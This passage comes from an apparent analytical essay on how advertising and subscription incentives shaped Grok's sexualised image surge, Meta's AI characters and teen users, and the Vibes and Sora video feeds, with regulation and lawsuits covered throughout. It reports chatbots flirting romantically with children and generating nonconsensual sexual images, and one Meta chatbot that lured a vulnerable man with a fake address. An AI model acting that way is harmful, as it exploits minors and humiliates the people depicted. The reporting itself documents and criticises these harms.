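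Advertisers avoiding the scandal could be part of that, but the evidence is thin. SpaceX does not list it as a cause. A company about to sell shares would rather report a technical problem than a damaged reputation, although it can also be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. In January, X's advertising chief told the trade publication Digiday that 97 of the platform's 100 largest advertisers had returned. But they could have returned with much smaller budgets, so revenue could still be weak.

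### The advertisers X had already lost

X's larger losses came earlier. SpaceX reports that ad revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, equal to a fifth of the whole segment's 2023 revenue of $2.96 billion, and attributes the fall to the "loss of advertising partners for X". X recovered $116 million of the lost ad revenue in 2025. The decline is larger when measured from the last results Twitter published before Musk bought it. Quarterly ad revenue fell from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the second quarter of 2026.

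In the worked example for Meta, a feature might drive away advertisers worth 0.1% of revenue. X's experience shows the loss can be hundreds of times larger. According to the prospectus, X's advertising contracts are typically short and cancellable, so a brand that dislikes what appears beside its ads can leave quickly.

This history supports the view that platforms struggle to sell users' attention to advertisers who do not trust the content beside their ads. But Musk also quarrelled with advertisers. He publicly told them, with an expletive, to stay away, and X sued some that had stopped spending. Some advertisers may therefore have left because of him rather than the posts beside their ads, and the $595 million figure does not separate the two reasons.

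By the time of the surge in December 2025, X's managers also had less to lose from a risk to brand safety, because advertising made up a smaller part of the company's income than it had in 2021. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that ads had become secondary to subscriptions and data licensing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk's X shows weaker sales after initial post-election surge* (2025). Chief executive Linda Yaccarino, who had spent her career in advertising, had left in July.

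### What a subscriber is worth

X earned $710 million from advertising in the first half of 2026, or $1.42 billion a year at that rate. SpaceX counts about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok, so advertising brings in roughly $2.60 per user a year. When X restricted the image tool in January, it offered people a subscription that cost $8 a month, or $96 a year. A subscriber who paid for a full year would therefore bring in about as much as a year of advertising shown to 37 average users.

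The average subscriber pays more than $96, because X and Grok also sell more expensive plans. Digital Applied (2026) cites a report by The Information that subscription revenue had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion by February. Paying subscribers rose from 4.9 million at the end of December to 6.3 million at the end of March, so each brought in about $160 to $200 a year.

| Source of revenue | Approximate amount per person per year |
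|---|---|
| Advertising, average monthly user | $2.60 |
| X subscription at $8 a month | $96 |
| Subscriptions, average X or Grok subscriber | $160 to $200 |

The comparison is rough. Doubling first-half ad revenue leaves out the busy advertising season at the end of the year, and the 550 million include people who use Grok without seeing ads on X. Subscribers are also probably heavier users who would have seen far more ads than average. But even if a subscriber would have seen ten times the average amount of advertising, worth $26 a year, and X lost all of it, X would still gain $70 a year before payment fees. Those fees rose by $18 million in the quarter while subscription revenue rose by $177 million, which suggests that they are about a tenth of subscription revenue.

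These figures explain why a paywall is attractive even if it reduces use. If it cost X a tenth of the ad revenue from each non-subscriber, or 26 cents a year, X would break even with about one person in 370 taking the $96 subscription. The paywall also saves X the computing costs of serving non-subscribers. X had much less reason to hesitate over charging for its most talked-about feature than a company that depends mainly on advertising, which would worry about showing fewer ads as free users lost interest.

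SpaceX reports that the infrastructure and computing costs it attributes to subscriber growth rose by $412 million in 2025, while revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million. On those figures, the added costs exceeded the added revenue, even before counting spending on developing new models.

### How much of the growth came from the surge

Grok's own subscriptions account for most of the new subscribers.

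| Paying subscribers | End of December 2025 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X plans | 4.1 million | 4.4 million |
| Grok plans | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Total, as SpaceX rounds it | 4.9 million | 6.3 million |

People who hit the January paywall were invited to buy an X plan, but the number of people with X plans rose by only 7%, while the number with Grok plans doubled. The March total includes SuperGrok Lite, a plan absent from the December total, so the new option may have brought in some of these people. Others may have come for a better model, or because they had heard of Grok during the scandal. The Grok app and website also continued to produce sexual content in private after X restricted the public account, which could have attracted subscribers too. The totals don't show how many people subscribed for each reason.

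If the extra 1.4 million subscribers joined evenly through the quarter, they paid for half of it on average. At $180 a year each, they would have brought in about $31 million, less than a fifth of the $177 million increase. The rest came from growth before the surge or from higher spending by existing subscribers. If all the new subscribers stayed, they would bring in about $63 million in every later quarter, far more than the $3.4 million of extra advertising in the generous example above.

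The surge could have been worth more to SpaceX through its share sale than through advertising. SpaceX planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each, and it told investors about its 550 million monthly users and how it meant to earn more from them. If a livelier user base persuaded investors to pay 1% more per share, SpaceX would raise an extra $750 million, about half of what X earns from advertising in a year. Nobody has shown that the surge had this effect. French prosecutors suspect that someone stoked the controversy to raise the companies' value before the listing, and at least financially, that is more plausible than a scheme to sell ads.

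Advertising's share of the segment's revenue has since fallen further, from about 42% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. Fortune (2026) attributes most of the segment's growth to deals under which Google and the AI company Anthropic use SpaceX's computers. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that segment revenue then reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Even if X's ad revenue had doubled since the spring, it would have made up less than a tenth of that.

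### Legal costs and the European investigation

The AI segment's legal expenses were $33 million higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, after rising by $189 million in 2025. SpaceX does not say how much of this concerns Grok's images, and X had other disputes to pay for, including those with former Twitter employees. Still, the first-quarter increase alone is about as large as the estimated revenue from that quarter's new subscribers. Several of the cases over the images began after that quarter, including Virginia's and Oregon's. The states demand that the companies hand over their gains, which would require a court to separate the revenue the images produced from their other revenue.

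National authorities had already acted against Grok when the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a formal investigation of X on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case could become one of the most expensive for X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok, including the risks of spreading illegal images, of violence against women and of harm to people's wellbeing. It also extended an investigation, begun in December 2023, into how X's systems recommend posts.

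One of the duties at issue requires a platform to assess any function with a critical impact on its risks, and send the Commission a report, before launching it. Such an assessment could have caught harms that an A/B test of the editor would miss, since most of the people harmed were not using it. If the editor was worth 1% of X's ad revenue, delaying it by three months would have cost only about $3.4 million in advertising. Competition with rival chatbots for users or investors would be a better reason to hurry than avoiding that loss.

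According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of the three annual risk reports that X had sent the Commission by December 2026 assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that X should have included Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service. Other platforms could also add risky features without reviewing them if they were allowed to leave their chatbots out of the assessment.

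The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on December 3. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings in a different case, over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024. The Commission must now let Meta reply before it can make a final decision and impose a fine. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings in the second half of 2028. Vergnolle also notes that the American government is pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly, which could slow the case against X or soften its result.

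The largest possible fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. For 2025 that would be about $192 million if only the AI segment's revenue counted, or $1.1 billion if all of SpaceX's did. Even the smaller amount would be many times any plausible advertising gain from the surge. But these are maximums, and a company discounts a fine that may be small, may never come and is years away, while new subscribers start paying immediately.

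### The EU ban on nudification

The EU has also banned offering or using AI systems that produce such images. The ban, an amendment to the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Kitson (*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), a company may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against creating this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Platforms where the images merely spread fall under the Digital Services Act instead.

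How much of Grok's output would now be illegal depends on the exact wording of the EU ban. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one new clause covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Many of the pictures in the January counts showed people in underwear or swimwear, and a bikini edit may not count as showing "intimate parts". A narrow reading would leave a large share of Grok's output outside the ban, however humiliating it was for the women concerned.

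The Commission's guidelines could settle this, but they are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban also came too late to cover the images of December 2025 and January 2026, so the Digital Services Act remains the EU's main tool for dealing with the surge. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one.

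Early enforcement against dedicated nudification services has been slow to show results. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. It should be easier to enforce the ban against X than against an anonymous website, since X has a large European audience and a parent company with billions in revenue. The ban also gives European regulators a reason to test whether SpaceX's automated checks on Grok work.

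## Meta's AI characters and teenage users

Meta depends on advertising far more than X does, so its chatbot characters are a better test of whether an advertising business discourages safeguards. In September 2023 Meta announced 28 of these characters for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, some with the faces of celebrities. The model Kendall Jenner played Billie, who gave advice like an older sister. The next year Meta dropped the celebrity versions and let users design and share their own characters.

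The characters appeared among people's ordinary conversations, in apps they already opened many times a day, and users didn't have to install or pay for anything. This gave Meta an advantage over start-ups such as Character.AI, which had to draw users to a new app. Meta also talked openly about companionship. In April 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted about 15. He thought AI could fill part of the gap, but said seeing people in person was better when possible.

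Senator Edward J. Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That figure covers every company's chatbots and includes teenagers who tried one and never went back. Markey had first written to Zuckerberg about the subject in September 2023, the month Meta announced the characters.

### What the content standards allowed

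In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Under these rules a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of an acceptable reply praised a shirtless eight-year-old's body as a masterpiece. The standards did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

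These rules came from a section on users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*. Companies often say in such cases that they could not tell how old a user was, but that would not explain these rules.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions. Spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies, which banned content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

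Several departments are less likely to have overlooked a whole section on how to talk to children than a single bad example, even in a document that long. But the standards described replies that staff should tolerate, which, according to the document, were not necessarily ideal. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

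The standards also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. Neither rule seems likely to have kept many people on Instagram longer, so Meta may have been lenient partly because it wanted chatbots that refuse less in general. The passages Reuters quoted also contain nothing like xAI's instruction to its companions to leave people wanting more.

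### The documents in the New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. In January 2026, a court filing made public some internal messages that his office had obtained from the company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes several of them.

| Date | Source | What it records |
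|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Objected to offering adults romantic characters portrayed as under 18 |
| January 2024 | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualise minors |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers, and opposed under-18 romantic characters for adults |
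| February 20, 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and racier conversations for adults |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romantic chatbots open to under-18s |

Sinha and Davis were stating their own views, so their messages are direct evidence that senior safety staff objected. The evidence about Zuckerberg is weaker because the filing cites only other people's accounts of what he thought or decided. The state used these messages to allege that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable safeguards.

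Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. The February message supports him on that point, though "at least younger teens" leaves it unclear what Zuckerberg wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds. Stone's reply, as Reuters quotes it, does not address the parental controls. One of the two employees wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control to turn the chatbots off, and that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark".

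None of the quoted messages mentions advertising, revenue or time spent. According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg preferred "general principles of choice and non-censorship". That could explain why he wanted adults to have more freedom, but it is a poor explanation for refusing an off switch, which would have given parents a choice. A wish to keep teenagers using the product would explain the refusal better. So might a launch deadline or a shortage of engineers, and the quoted messages are not enough to establish which it was.

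The case went to trial in two phases, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March 2026 a jury decided the claims under the state's consumer protection law. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, and in August he ordered the company to pay another $567 million to repair the damage. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. Economists make the same comparison when a company profits from an activity that harms other people.

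KSL NewsRadio reports that Biedscheid's ruling also requires Meta to block romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and children, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to act out or discuss sexualised encounters with a child. But according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the restrictions apply only in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and it has said it will appeal. Both payments concern harm on Facebook and Instagram more generally, so they do not show how much Meta might have had to pay over the chatbots alone.

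### What a restriction costs and what it prevents

Users see few ads or none while talking to a character, so Meta benefits when the character brings them back to the feed. A teenager who opens Instagram every day to answer a character forms a habit and may still use the app as an adult, when advertisers will pay more to reach them. When Meta makes the character refuse romantic roleplay, some teenagers lose interest, and an A/B test will show the drop in return visits within days.

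The harm takes much longer to appear and affects far fewer people. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted 'sensual' chats with kids* describes the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a fake address in New York. Few cases are that easy to trace to a chatbot. Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino (*Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026) that families and doctors may never learn what a child saw because the child saw it privately on a screen.

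To estimate roughly how much Meta could gain, suppose 10 million American teenagers use the characters and each brings in $200 of ad revenue a year, in line with Zuckerberg's remark that the American figure is in the hundreds of dollars. If the characters increase the time these teenagers spend in the feed by 2%, Meta gains $40 million a year. If they also stop 3% of the teenagers from leaving Instagram, Meta keeps another $60 million a year for as long as those users stay. The total of $100 million is about 0.04% of Meta's annual ad revenue at the third-quarter rate. The gain would be smaller if conversations took time away from the feed, and computing costs would reduce it further.

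If a lawsuit over the characters could cost $9.89 billion, the amount Meta set aside in the third quarter for its settlement with the states, the $100 million gain would justify the risk only if the chance of such a loss were below about 1% a year. If Meta would pay five years later and discounted future costs by 10% a year, the threshold would rise to 1.6%, so delay makes the risk look only slightly more acceptable.

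Most restrictions would cost less than the full $100 million. If a third of the benefit came from romantic conversations, banning them would cost $33 million a year, and the ban would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of the same loss by 0.3 percentage points. But the share could be much higher. In an email included in the New Mexico filing, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. If Clegg was right, banning romantic conversations would have removed much of what drew teenagers to the characters.

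On these assumptions, advertising revenue is a weak reason for a company to accept the risk. Meta may have thought a lawsuit very unlikely, or it may have cared more about keeping teenagers from forming habits with a rival's chatbot. The decision-makers' incentives may also have differed from the company's. A product team sees falling use in its results, while the legal department pays for a lawsuit years later, after many of the team have moved on.

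Meta introduced stronger limits as legal and political pressure grew. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with characters, the kind of control its employees said Zuckerberg had rejected in 2024. In January 2026 it said it would remove teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. Fine Day Radio's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that the pause covered anyone who had given a minor's birthday, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. Both groups could still use the Meta AI assistant.

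The announcement came a week before a trial in Los Angeles over the harm that social media does to children, and about ten days before the one in New Mexico. The timing suggests that litigation influenced the decision, although Meta had already been working on the parental controls. Meta's ad revenue grew 33% in the quarter when the pause was due to begin. That growth was many times larger than the loss estimated above, so it would have hidden such a loss, but it does show that Meta could afford to restrict teenagers' access.

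### The settlement with 48 states

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta settled on August 26, in the second week of the trial. *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states*, by Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, reports that the agreement covers 48 states. New Mexico did not join because it had already won its own case, and Florida did not join because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient. The settlement needed court approval, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

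The headline figure of $18 billion is a maximum. Meta (2026) says it will pay about $12.7 billion in annual instalments over ten years, and will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and make matching payments. Some of the states announced a total of up to $17.1 billion, with $12.1 billion guaranteed, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Most of the difference is probably due to a separate agreement with Texas, worth more than $1 billion according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*.

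*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports the resulting charge as $9.89 billion, which is about 16%, or two weeks' worth, of the third quarter's ad revenue. The charge is smaller than the total guaranteed payments, probably because Meta will pay them over a decade. Ten equal annual instalments of $1.27 billion, discounted at 5% a year, are worth about $9.8 billion today.

Most of the new rules concern how long teenagers use the feed and what they see there. By default, Facebook and Instagram will limit teenagers to two hours a day in total and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can remove the daily limit. The apps will mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and let teenagers choose a feed that does not select posts based on their past behaviour.

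No term in Meta's announcement restricts what AI characters may talk about or whether minors may use them. Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped for a national settlement that included New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". The settlement's age checks could still affect chatbots indirectly, because a company must know which users are teenagers to apply rules for them. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults, and must meet set accuracy levels.

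The time limits do not apply to direct messages, which Meta says it exempted so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. Meta did not say in its announcement whether conversations with AI characters count as messages. If they do, and Meta restores teenagers' access to the characters, a teenager who had used up two hours on the feed could keep talking to a chatbot. Meta would then have a new reason to promote the characters, since they would be among the few things it could still offer that teenager until the next day.

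The states may still be able to sue over chatbots. According to PPC Land, the settlement preserves claims from investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, dated the day before the agreement, but the public court papers do not include the letter. Individuals and school districts can also continue their own lawsuits.

### Whether $18 billion changes the calculation

The guaranteed payments come to $1.27 billion a year. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* compares the deal with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The annual cost is about 0.6% of that revenue if Meta pays only the guaranteed amount and 0.9% if it pays everything. Rossini (2026) argues in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that the payment works much like a small tax.

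Most of these instalments are fixed, however, whereas a tax on sales rises with sales. Meta will owe the guaranteed amount whether or not it launches another companion for teenagers, so the payments themselves do not make another launch less attractive. The settlement can affect that decision only by changing what Meta expects a future lawsuit to cost. In the worked example, raising the annual chance of a $9.89 billion loss from 0.5% to 2% would raise the expected annual cost from $49 million to $198 million, and the characters would no longer be worth the risk.

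The states had been seeking around $200 billion, according to Associated Press (2026), and Meta settled for less than a tenth of that. New Mexico, which took its case to judgment, won far more per resident. Its two awards total $942 million, or about $450 for each of its roughly 2.1 million residents, while the multistate deal comes to at most $57 for each of some 315 million people. At New Mexico's rate, those states would have won about $140 billion. But Meta may get the New Mexico awards overturned on appeal, and the other states could have lost at trial.

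Penalties for each violation may deter a company more than a fixed payment, because they can grow with the number of people affected. Gerut reports that in October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, after a jury found more than 43 million violations. Meta plans to appeal that decision as well. If a court counted every sexualised conversation with a teenager as a violation, a character's popularity would increase Meta's legal liability as well as its revenue.

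Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told Gioino that the settlement payments were not large enough to change how Meta pursues young users. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) goes further and argues that the advertising business is working as intended when design holds young people's attention. The settlement leaves that business in place but reduces the attention Meta can sell. A teenager who would have spent three hours a day on Instagram will see about a third fewer ads under the two-hour limit, unless a parent removes it. That continuing loss may influence how Meta runs the feed more than the instalments do, but the AI characters have no equivalent limit.

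The conditional $5.3 billion shows how much competition matters to Meta. In its announcement, Meta argued that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another, and it agreed to stricter limits if its rivals are bound too. The first company to restrict its chatbots faces the same problem, whether it earns money from ads or subscriptions. Rules that cover every company reduce that disadvantage, though Meta also has an interest in seeing YouTube and TikTok pay.

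### Inquiries and bills on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The seven were Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI. The commission issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The answers could show whether Meta tracked how its characters affected the time users spent in the feed. Such tracking would be much stronger evidence of an advertising motive than the messages in the New Mexico filing.

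An early version of California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people talking and that slot machines also use. Legislators removed that rule before the governor signed the bill in October 2025. The law instead requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. A company can comply and still design a character to bring teenagers back the next day.

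Later the same month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Under a ban, companies could no longer gain from teenagers' use of companions. But teenagers whom the product does not harm would also lose it, and adults would have to prove their age.

On the day the settlement was announced, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already drafting a New Mexico bill to extend child safety protections to chatbots. About two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.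 Many of them had just signed the settlement, so they evidently did not expect it to solve the problem on its own.

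## AI-generated video feeds: Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora

People talk to Meta's AI characters away from most of its ads, but watch short videos in feeds where Meta already sells a lot of advertising. AI-generated video can therefore earn ad revenue more directly than a chatbot can. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated clips, and within days OpenAI launched a similar app called Sora. OpenAI sold no ads at the time, so comparing the two helps separate the influence of advertising from that of ordinary efforts to attract users.

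### Design and early use

Meta put Vibes at the centre of the app for its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), people could make a clip from scratch or "remix" someone else's by changing its music or style. They could post the result to Vibes or send it to Stories and Reels on Instagram and Facebook. Anyone who saw a Meta AI video on Instagram could tap it to make their own version. Meta did not announce any ads inside Vibes, but clips sent to Reels appear in a feed that already shows ads.

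*Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes Sora, too, as a social network, with a vertical feed of 10-second clips that people could like, comment on and remix. Sora put more emphasis on making videos with friends, and users could create a likeness of themselves and let others put it in their clips. According to *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps*, free users could make a limited number of clips, while people paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro could make unlimited clips at twice the length and a higher resolution.

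Sora was popular at launch. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that people downloaded it 100,000 times on the first day, although they needed an invitation to use it. It reportedly passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. But by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* (2026).

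Vibes' audience is harder to estimate. *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Similarweb that the Meta AI app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to October 17. That includes people who opened the app only to use the assistant or manage their Meta glasses. Even if all 2.7 million watched Vibes, they were less than 0.1% of the people who used Meta's apps each day.

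Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimates that by summer the app had 1.4 million installs on Android phones but only about 136,000 monthly users. These figures leave out iPhones and people who watched Vibes in the Meta AI app, but they suggest that most people who tried the separate app did not keep using it.

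### How more clips could bring in more ad revenue

Zuckerberg told investors in October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), that AI video would increase "the amount of content inventory that can be shown in Instagram and Facebook", and that this should raise engagement. He also talked about giving people new creative tools, but his comments about inventory and engagement are much clearer evidence of an advertising motive than anything quoted from the New Mexico filing about Meta's chatbots.

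People post generated clips, and Meta's ranking system predicts how much each viewer will like them and shows the ones with the highest predictions. If the new clips include something better than the viewer would otherwise have seen, the viewer may keep scrolling, and Meta can show more ads between the videos. This can work even if most generated clips attract no viewers, as long as the system finds the few that people want to watch.

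However, each increase in supply helps less than the one before. Suppose that a viewer's liking for different clips follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that ranking always finds the best one. The best of 10 clips will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 above, the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above, and the best of 10,000 will be 3.85 above. Going from 10 clips to 100 improves the best clip by 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 improves it by only 0.61, despite adding 100 times as many clips. Real ranking systems also make mistakes, and AI clips may be worse on average than those already in the feed.

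Extra supply should therefore be most valuable to viewers who have little to choose from, such as people with unusual interests or speakers of a language with few creators. It adds much less for an English speaker who likes football.

Meta's free video generator also makes Meta pay more for videos that nobody watches. When someone films such a video, that person has wasted the effort, and Meta pays only to store and process the file. When someone uses the generator, Meta pays for every attempt. Meta would do better financially if people made clips with another company's tool and posted them to Reels, because the other company would then pay to generate them.

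### How many views pay for a clip

Meta earns about 19 cents in ad revenue per daily user per day. If people spend an average of an hour a day in its apps, which is an assumption because Meta does not publish the figure, ten seconds of viewing brings in about 0.053 cents. Suppose that generating a ten-second clip costs 10 cents. That is also an assumption, and the real cost depends on the model, the resolution and the chips. The number of full views needed to cover the cost is:

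*Views needed = cost per clip × clips generated for each one posted ÷ (ad revenue per view × share of viewing that is extra)*

| Cost of generating a clip | Clips generated for each one posted | Share of viewing that is extra | Views needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1 | All | 190 |
| 10 cents | 1 | A tenth | 1,900 |
| 10 cents | 4 | A tenth | 7,600 |
| 1 cent | 4 | A tenth | 760 |

The share of viewing that is extra accounts for viewing that only replaces other viewing, and the number of clips generated for each one posted accounts for attempts that people discard.

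The average clip can pass 7,600 views only if people watch far more than they generate, though a popular clip can easily do so. Suppose each user of a feed watches for ten minutes a day, enough for 60 clips. If 1% of users generate five clips a day each, there is one new clip for every 20 users, and the average clip gets 1,200 views. If 30% of users generate five a day, the average is only 40 views. At 10 cents a clip, the feed averaging 1,200 views covers its costs if all the viewing is extra but loses money if only a tenth of it is, while the feed averaging 40 views loses money in both cases.

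An advertising business wants a few people to make clips and many to watch them. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* applies an old rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or share and 1% create. On this view, Vibes was designed for the 90% and Sora for the 9%. The percentages weren't measured on either app, but the distinction fits the two businesses. If nobody else watches a keen creator's clips, a company that funds generation with ads loses money on that creator, while one that charges for generation can still make money.

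Reels earns so much that even a small gain could pay for a lot of AI video. Its revenue run rate had passed $50 billion a year by October 2025. If AI clips increased that by 0.1%, the extra $50 million a year would pay for about 1.4 million clips a day at 10 cents each. But Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta's apps and ads business was "compute-starved", so Meta might have earned more by using the same chips to improve recommendations. When an analyst asked about profit margins on AI content, he said it was too early to know.

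### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would shut Sora down. The app and website were to close on April 26, and the API, which let other companies use the model in their own products, on September 24 (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). OpenAI told Engadget that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would continue research to help robots with physical tasks (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reported that the app was using significant computing power while OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

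Sora earned very little to offset that cost. EcomCrew puts the app's lifetime revenue from in-app purchases at about $2.1 million. At the assumed 10 cents a clip, that would pay for 21 million clips, or about six for each of the app's November downloads. The figure may leave out revenue from people who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro partly to use Sora, in which case it understates what the app brought in.

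Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes Sora as an attempt to win attention and potentially advertising money. Ads probably would not have saved it. Even at Meta's average ad rate, someone who watched for ten minutes and made one clip would have brought in about 3 cents and cost 10 cents. OpenAI would also have had to build an ad business from nothing.

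Sora's launch shows that a company without ad revenue will also build a feed with likes, remixes and endless scrolling. The app's failure suggests that investors can restrain a popular product as well as encourage it. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the decision to close Sora to a possible stock market listing, because OpenAI was likely to cut unprofitable products first as it prepared for one.

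Meta continued to invest in AI video. It announced its own video model, Muse Video, on July 7, 2026, in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, and later that month told investors how much new content it expected. But Zuckerberg, who had praised Vibes in October 2025, did not mention Vibes in his opening remarks on the January or July 2026 investor calls. Meta may now care more about generating clips for Instagram and Facebook than about running a separate feed for them.

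### Meta's usage figures and AI dubbing

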